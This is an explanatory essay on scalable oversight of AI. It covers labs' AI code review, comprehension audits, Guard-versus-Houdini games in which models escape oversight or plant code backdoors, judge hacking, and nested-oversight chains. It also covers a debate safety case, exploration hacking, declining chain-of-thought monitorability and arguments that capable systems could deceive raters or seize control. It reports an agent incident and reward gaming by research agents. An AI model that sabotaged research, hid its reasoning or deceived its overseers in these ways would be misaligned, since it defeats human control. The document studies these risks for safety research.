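Programming is the most important of these subjects for AI companies because their models now write much of the code used to build the next ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. By this definition, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. The definition does not require the person to understand the work.

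The paper also quotes staff on how they check it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as "roon", said that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra read the first one's output, although people still read the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described several stages of AI adoption. At the third, where Cherny places Anthropic, the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions.

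The paper states that there is no documented case of leading laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. These accounts are consistent with that statement if it refers to designed protocols such as debate. Anthropic did try a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4, but that was an experiment and brought no clear gain. However, if scalable oversight includes any use of AI to check work that people cannot keep up with, the laboratories already use it every day.

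The remarks by Selsam, roon and Cherny describe working habits and contain no error rates, so they cannot show whether the AI reviewers are any good. Acceptance rates alone would not help much either. Suppose two AI reviewers each examine the same 1,000 changes, of which 50 have serious defects:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 940 | 940 |
| Defective changes rejected | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
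| Sound changes rejected | 15 of 950 | 55 of 950 |

Both accept 94% of the changes, but A lets through 5 defects and B lets through 45. To tell them apart, a laboratory could plant defects, as OpenAI did when it tested CriticGPT. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes two related proposals by Chan and colleagues (2026). In "oversight red-teaming", a laboratory directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its normal oversight notices. In a retrospective, it works out how much review each known defect had received and how long the defect went undetected. A retrospective uses real defects, but it leaves out undiscovered ones, and the results arrive only after the code has been in use.

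Human attention to code also seems to be falling outside the laboratories. In leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, the paper found that the amount of code grew while human review comments per line fell. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still. Better code might also need fewer comments, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that more bugs get through.

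### Testing whether people understand the work

Scalable oversight tries to supervise work that people do not fully understand. Under the comprehension audits the paper proposes, a laboratory would instead have to stop developing such work until its staff understood it.

An independent auditor would choose an important contribution, such as a new dataset or a change in how a model learns, and question the people responsible for it. They would have to answer without AI help, as in a thesis defense. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and the process behind it, and know its main findings well. They would not have to explain the trained model's inner workings beyond what is generally known in the industry. If they failed, they would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures,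 their unit could lose its permission to release anything.

Because auditors would examine only a sample, they would be better at finding widespread gaps in staff understanding than a single dangerous contribution. If staff did not understand a fifth of all contributions, 20 random audits would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If one contribution in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of including it would be 2%. Auditing important contributions instead of random ones would improve the odds only if the auditors could tell which ones were likely to be dangerous.

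The case for audits relies partly on research into how people use automation. The paper cites experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to read and debug code. These findings suggest that understanding can decline without anyone intending it and that the prospect of an audit might slow the decline. They do not show that staff who pass an audit will catch more errors, since a programmer who can explain a system's design may still overlook a subtle bug in it.

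For code and research that a proof assistant can't check, requiring audits would also limit development to work that people can still explain, even when an AI system could do better work that they could not explain. By contrast, Commelin's team could vouch for a proof they did not fully understand because the proof assistant Lean had checked every step.

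## Whether the results extend far beyond human level

The experts who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof knew the physics and had a proof assistant, but the overseers of a system far beyond human level might have no expertise in the work and no exact checker. Nobody can test an oversight method in that situation until such a system exists. Until then, researchers can measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between existing models widens, and debate whether the trend would continue.

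### Four games between guards and escape artists

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most direct measurement. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight:

- **Mafia.** Five Guards try to work out, by discussion and voting, which player is the hidden Houdini.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for different answers and the Guard judges.
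- **Backdoor Code.** Houdini changes a working program so that it fails on one secret input, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** Houdini plays an AI trying to break out of a fictional company while the Guard plays its monitor. Another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The researchers measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role rose with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's. With a gap that large, people on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

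| Game | Guard's skill as models improve | Houdini's skill as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. Debate's success rate is much higher than the other games' mostly because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect judgment.

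All four percentages are also extrapolations, because they assume a gap of 400 points and the weakest and strongest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, far behind current systems, and the models tried to deceive only because their prompts told them to. The low figure for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks. Better models were more likely to write a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models.

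The slopes of the lines may be more informative than the percentages. In three of the four games, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than its opponent's. If that continued, an overseer slightly weaker than its opponent would do better at high levels of ability than at low ones. This would help AI overseers, which keep improving, but not a human overseer whose ability stays the same.

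Skill at a game can also reach a ceiling, beyond which more intelligence doesn't help. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues allow for such ceilings in their general model and found one in a simple counting game. If there is a ceiling on how well anyone can deceive a careful judge, systems that have reached it would not become harder to oversee as they grew more capable. The 400-point estimates assume that neither side reaches a ceiling.

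### Judge quality and the size of the gap

A wide gap usually means a weak judge, so it is hard to tell whether the gap or the judge's own weakness does the damage. Haosen Wang tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small models on school mathematics against judges of different sizes, in 12 combinations. These are the results for the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, and three judges from one family:

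| Judge's parameters | Chance that it rates a right answer above a wrong one | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 44.9% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 84.4% | 26.5% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 88.5% | 16.1% | 47% |

Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at the start ended up less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily have been zero. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, a judge 6.3 times the size of the model it judged was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge that was only 4.9 times the size of its model but better at the task.

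Wang tested too few combinations to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. The experiment also provides little evidence about weak overseers, because in 11 of the 12 combinations the judge was at least as large as the model in training. The only smaller judge solved about as many of the problems as the model it judged. None of the models in training had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues' experiment used a judge weaker than the model, and weakening it further made judge hacking start sooner. But weakening a judge also widens the gap, so this result doesn't separate the two effects either.

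If the judge's own quality does matter most, developers could keep up with more capable systems by building better judges. They would still have to choose those judges carefully, because judges of similar size can perform very differently. In Wang's runs, judges of seven or eight billion parameters from three developers ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

### Crossing a large gap in small steps

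Nested oversight is the usual answer to the worry that people will be too weak to judge superhuman systems. People oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system oversees a slightly more capable one, and so on. The argument needs five premises:

1. People can reliably oversee the first system in the chain.
2. A system that has passed oversight will honestly try to oversee its successor.
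3. Each new system is only a little more capable than its overseer.
4. Skill at overseeing keeps up with skill at evading oversight.
5. Someone notices and corrects a failed step before it affects the rest of the chain.

If all five hold, no overseer ever faces a large gap, even though the last system may be far beyond human understanding.

Experiments on human judges and assistants give mixed results on whether people can oversee the first system. There is hardly any evidence that a system which passes oversight will be an honest overseer, because experimenters tell a model to act as judge and assume that it tries. The size of each step depends on how AI development goes. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects capability jumps over the next few years at least as large as those of the past three years, based partly on unpublished internal results. Three of the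 four games give some encouragement that oversight can keep up with evasion, but Backdoor Code does not.

Even small risks add up over a chain. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. Raising each step's reliability to 99% increases that chance to about 90%, and 99.9% increases it to about 99%. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want the chance of nuclear reactor core damage kept below 1 in 10,000 a year. To keep the failure rate of a ten-step chain that low, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

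The 95% is the chance that a whole generation of oversight produces a trustworthy system, not a judge's accuracy on individual questions. That chance depends on what kind of errors the judge makes as well as how many, and nobody has measured it.

Taking more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues worked out the best compromise for players with Elo ratings. In the simplest case, where both roles gain equally from general ability, the chance of success is

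[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

where D is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of steps, and A is the Guard's rating advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Suppose the total gap is 1,000 points and the advantage is 600, so that a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 97% of the time:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
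| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Splitting the gap into steps greatly raises the chance of success at first, but beyond some point extra steps lower it. If the Guard had no built-in advantage, splitting would not help at all, and the best plan would be a single step with a 0.3% chance of success. Small steps therefore help only in forms of oversight where checking is already easier than evading.

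The same calculation applies to how long people could keep control if developers kept building stronger systems. With a 5% chance of irreversible failure in each generation and two generations a year, the chance that people would still be in control would fall to half after about seven years. Engels and colleagues propose this "control half-life" as a measure of risk, but no one has reliable numbers to calculate it yet.

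### Errors that get past every check

The 60% figure assumes the steps fail independently. It can be too low if the steps share a weakness. For example, if one flaw in the method has a 5% chance of ruining all ten steps, and nothing else can go wrong, the chain succeeds 95% of the time.

Errors that the overseer shares with its backup checks are dangerous because the backups won't catch them. Suppose a process has ten steps and each fails 5% of the time. The chance of getting through all ten safely is about 60%. If a separate check catches four out of five failures and the developers then repeat those steps, the chance rises to about 90%. But if the check has the same blind spots as the overseer, it catches nothing and the chance stays at about 60%. The developers might still believe it was 90%, since they can't tell whether a check that finds no faults is working.

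A reader raised this problem in a comment on Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*. The reader argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, rather than because individual scientists have excellent judgment. If copies of one model did most of the research, the whole field could make the same mistakes. These mistakes would also be hard to isolate, because a model makes many small judgment calls even in routine work, such as which results to plot and which patterns to report.

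Leike agreed that correlated errors were a real worry, but expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. Leike also thought most of the small judgment calls would not matter much. The human check works only for results people can evaluate, so it protects the early steps of the chain better than the later ones.

Later steps would need other sources of independence. Models from different developers are one possibility, though Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An exact checker such as Lean does not depend on a model's judgment, but it can settle few questions outside mathematics and programming. Developers could also show several overseers the same planted flaw and measure how often they all miss it, but this would reveal shared blind spots only for the kinds of flaw developers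 thought to plant.

### Handing the problem to AI researchers

Leike's case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* avoids most of the chain. On this view, people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) themselves. They can read and understand what such a model is doing because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, so could a model with the same ability, and many copies of it could work on the problem at once.

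The evidence in favour is that alignment improved during 2025 even though companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which Leike had feared would make alignment worse. Anthropic, where Leike works, measures alignment with automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Models from September and November 2025 did much better on this test than those from May. Leike calls the test very imperfect but the best available. He also reports that simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, and that Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code.

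Leike says developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. The team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, where success is a matter of judgment, and made little progress. Leike did not know why, but guessed that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels.

Alignment research is itself a fuzzy task, which makes this a serious gap in the plan. Leike suggests that automated researchers could work on the large part of the field that already has measurable goals, such as the PGR. They could also try many ideas without good taste in choosing them, and people could filter the results afterwards. The automated study of weak-to-strong training supports the first suggestion, since nine agents made rapid progress towards a measurable goal. However, the agents kept finding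 ways to score well without solving the intended problem. Results so far on *TASTE*, the test with 92 pairs of safety proposals, give little sign that current models can do the filtering themselves.

A second difficulty is that AI-assisted oversight is supposed to make AI trustworthy but needs trustworthy AI to do the assisting. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Leike's plan avoids it if a human-level automated researcher is enough, because people can check its work directly. If aligning a superintelligence takes more than human ability, people would have to trust a researcher they cannot check, which is the original problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith concludes that the approach has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways.

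### A problem of degree

The line between work that people can check and work that they cannot may be less sharp than it seems. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that, for most of what early powerful systems do, people could judge any single action if they spent long enough on it, but the systems will take too many actions for people to do this every time.

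If a company's AI agents make 100,000 changes to its software and its reviewers have 10,000 hours to check them, each change gets an average of six minutes. A vulnerability that takes two days to find would get through, even though the same reviewers would find it if they knew where to look. On this view, an oversight method succeeds if it gives the same quality of review in less human time, or better review in the same time, even if it doesn't help reviewers understand things that were previously beyond them. Speed also matters, because an agent may be waiting for permission to act, and training works less well when labels arrive late.

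Some studies gave people only five minutes with a long story, or 45 seconds with a school mathematics problem. If lack of time is the main problem for overseers, as Shlegeris thinks, the gains in these studies are direct evidence of progress, even though the time limits can seem artificial because the overseers would have managed easily with more time.

Shlegeris also acknowledges that the argument would not apply to actions so subtle that checking one would use up the AI project's entire budget, since it would then make no practical difference whether people could eventually understand it. Shlegeris considers such actions implausible for the first systems capable of transforming the world, which may not be much smarter than people, but this reasoning does not cover later systems.

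### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a hypothetical safety case for an AI system trained by debate. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

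The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It gets a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. To show that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

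1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot do unacceptable harm.

The last claim shows how this approach can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose a job involves 200 actions, the agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of them, and effective sabotage would take at least ten. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more in one job is about 1 in 25,000. But the agent could also average 1% by completing 19 jobs flawlessly and then taking 40 harmful actions in the next. The sketch therefore relies on frequent retraining, and on resetting the datacentre so that the agent cannot coordinate its mistakes across jobs. Buhl and colleagues also assume the worst case, in which every remaining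 mistake is as harmful as the agent could make it.

The weakest point is the claim about training. An agent could avoid trying a strategy that training would reward, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wanted to hide from people. The safety case needs evidence that the agent is not doing this, and Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to get it. They suggest several approaches, such as continuing to train one debater against a fixed opponent to see whether it finds winning moves that the original training missed.

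They also expect it to be very difficult to show that human judgments are free of systematic error. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judgments with known answers, but this may not tell them much about subjects that lack known answers. The proofs about debate since 2025 have strengthened the theoretical part of the argument, but they do not help with exploration hacking or with errors by the judge.

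Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only work where a few mistakes are tolerable. Where a single action could be catastrophic, a low average error rate is no protection, and retraining the system afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues hope that a system used in the safer setting could do the research needed for the more dangerous setting, which is close to Leike's plan.

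Some safety engineers would want a broader argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment, including this one, for departing from established practice in other industries, where safety cases are used to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The paper finds that alignment work seldom uses them that way.

### Reasons to expect a break above human level

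Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that simple scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected. But he also said that "once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down." Leike would probably agree, since "on easy mode" means much the same thing. They differ more in emphasis than in what they think current methods can do.

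Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the original debate proposal and the safety case, is also sceptical. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving expected a "phase shift" when systems pass from human level to superintelligence. All existing data come from before the shift, so they cannot show whether good behaviour will continue after it. Irving thinks that the AI companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

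One of Irving's reasons is an experience at DeepMind around 2022. Researchers had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by current standards, and Irving accepts that better models may carry safe behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but does not want to depend on it.

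Pachocki also considers generalisation the fundamental difficulty, and cites more recent evidence from an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's main way of checking whether alignment has generalised is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this text so that models have no incentive to hide anything in it. But newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at controlling what they write. This matters for nested oversight because an overseer can supervise a stronger system more easily if it can read that system's reasoning. Pachocki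 doubts that any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Yudkowsky (2022) makes the most pessimistic arguments in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that human raters make systematic errors, so an accurate model of their ratings has to include those errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly, and then did whatever would earn the highest ones, would exploit the errors. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about human supervisors, and the experiments on judge hacking show the mechanism in small models. Those experiments also show that such exploitation is not inevitable, since the model in Kenton and colleagues' debate runs improved at mathematics without collapsing into manipulation. However, Yudkowsky's argument concerns much stronger optimisation than these experiments used.

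A related argument is that ratings never truly measure whether an action was good, because a sufficiently capable system could also earn high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of the rating process. Better oversight methods make deception harder, but Yudkowsky would expect a sufficiently capable system to get past them.

Yudkowsky also argues that a good record of oversight may be misleading, because some problems can appear only once a system is capable enough to defeat its overseers. A weaker system has no such option to consider. A chain of oversight could therefore work for six generations and first meet one of these problems at the seventh. Rapid progress could also bring several of them at once, and developers might not get a second chance. They cannot safely practise on systems that are already dangerous, so what they learn from weaker systems has to carry over to stronger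 ones.

AI progress has so far been gradual enough for developers to see misbehaviour in one model and correct it in the next. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would suffice, told Transformer that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. The gradual progress so far is evidence against a sudden leap, but it doesn't address the problems that Yudkowsky expects to stay hidden until a system is strong enough to win against humans.

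### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes concern facts that researchers could investigate with existing models:

| Question | A test that would help |
|---|---|
| Does skill at overseeing keep up with skill at evading it? | Repeat the Guard and Houdini games with current models trained to evade oversight |
| Does the gap matter, or only the judge's quality? | Train much stronger models against judges that are weaker than they are |
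| Do different overseers miss the same errors? | Show the same planted flaws to people and to models from several developers |
| Can oversight work on fuzzy tasks? | Score it on research whose value later became clear |
| Can developers detect exploration hacking? | Train a model to hold back deliberately and see whether a second team notices |

Results from such tests should change the minds of reasonable people on either side. If overseers fell steadily behind as models improved, Leike's plan would look much worse. If they kept pace over a wide range of capability levels, the argument that oversight will break down early would look much weaker.

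The other disputes are about whether superhuman systems will differ in kind. Shlegeris expects the first dangerous systems to do work that people could check with enough effort, while Yudkowsky expects any much smarter system to have options that its overseers never considered. Leike thinks the hardest part can be left to an automated researcher, which assumes that a system can be capable enough to solve it while people can still check its work. More success below human level will not settle these disputes, because it is compatible with all of these views.

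Narrow subjects offer a partial test, because AI can pass human level in one of them long before it does so in general. It has already done so in mathematics, and Lean still rejects invalid proofs, so passing human level doesn't break every form of oversight. A subject such as long-range forecasting would be more informative if AI were clearly better at it than people, because overseers would have only human or AI judgment to rely on until events showed who was right. Even then, the system would probably have no way to take control of its overseers, so the test would leave out the possibility that worries Yudkowsky most.

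Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to study the question theoretically, using mathematical models and scaled-down experiments designed to reproduce problems that arise only above human level. The aim is not necessarily to prove a system safe, since developers could also use a proof that a training method must fail once the system becomes more capable than its judge. They would then know to stop relying on that method without having to build the system first.
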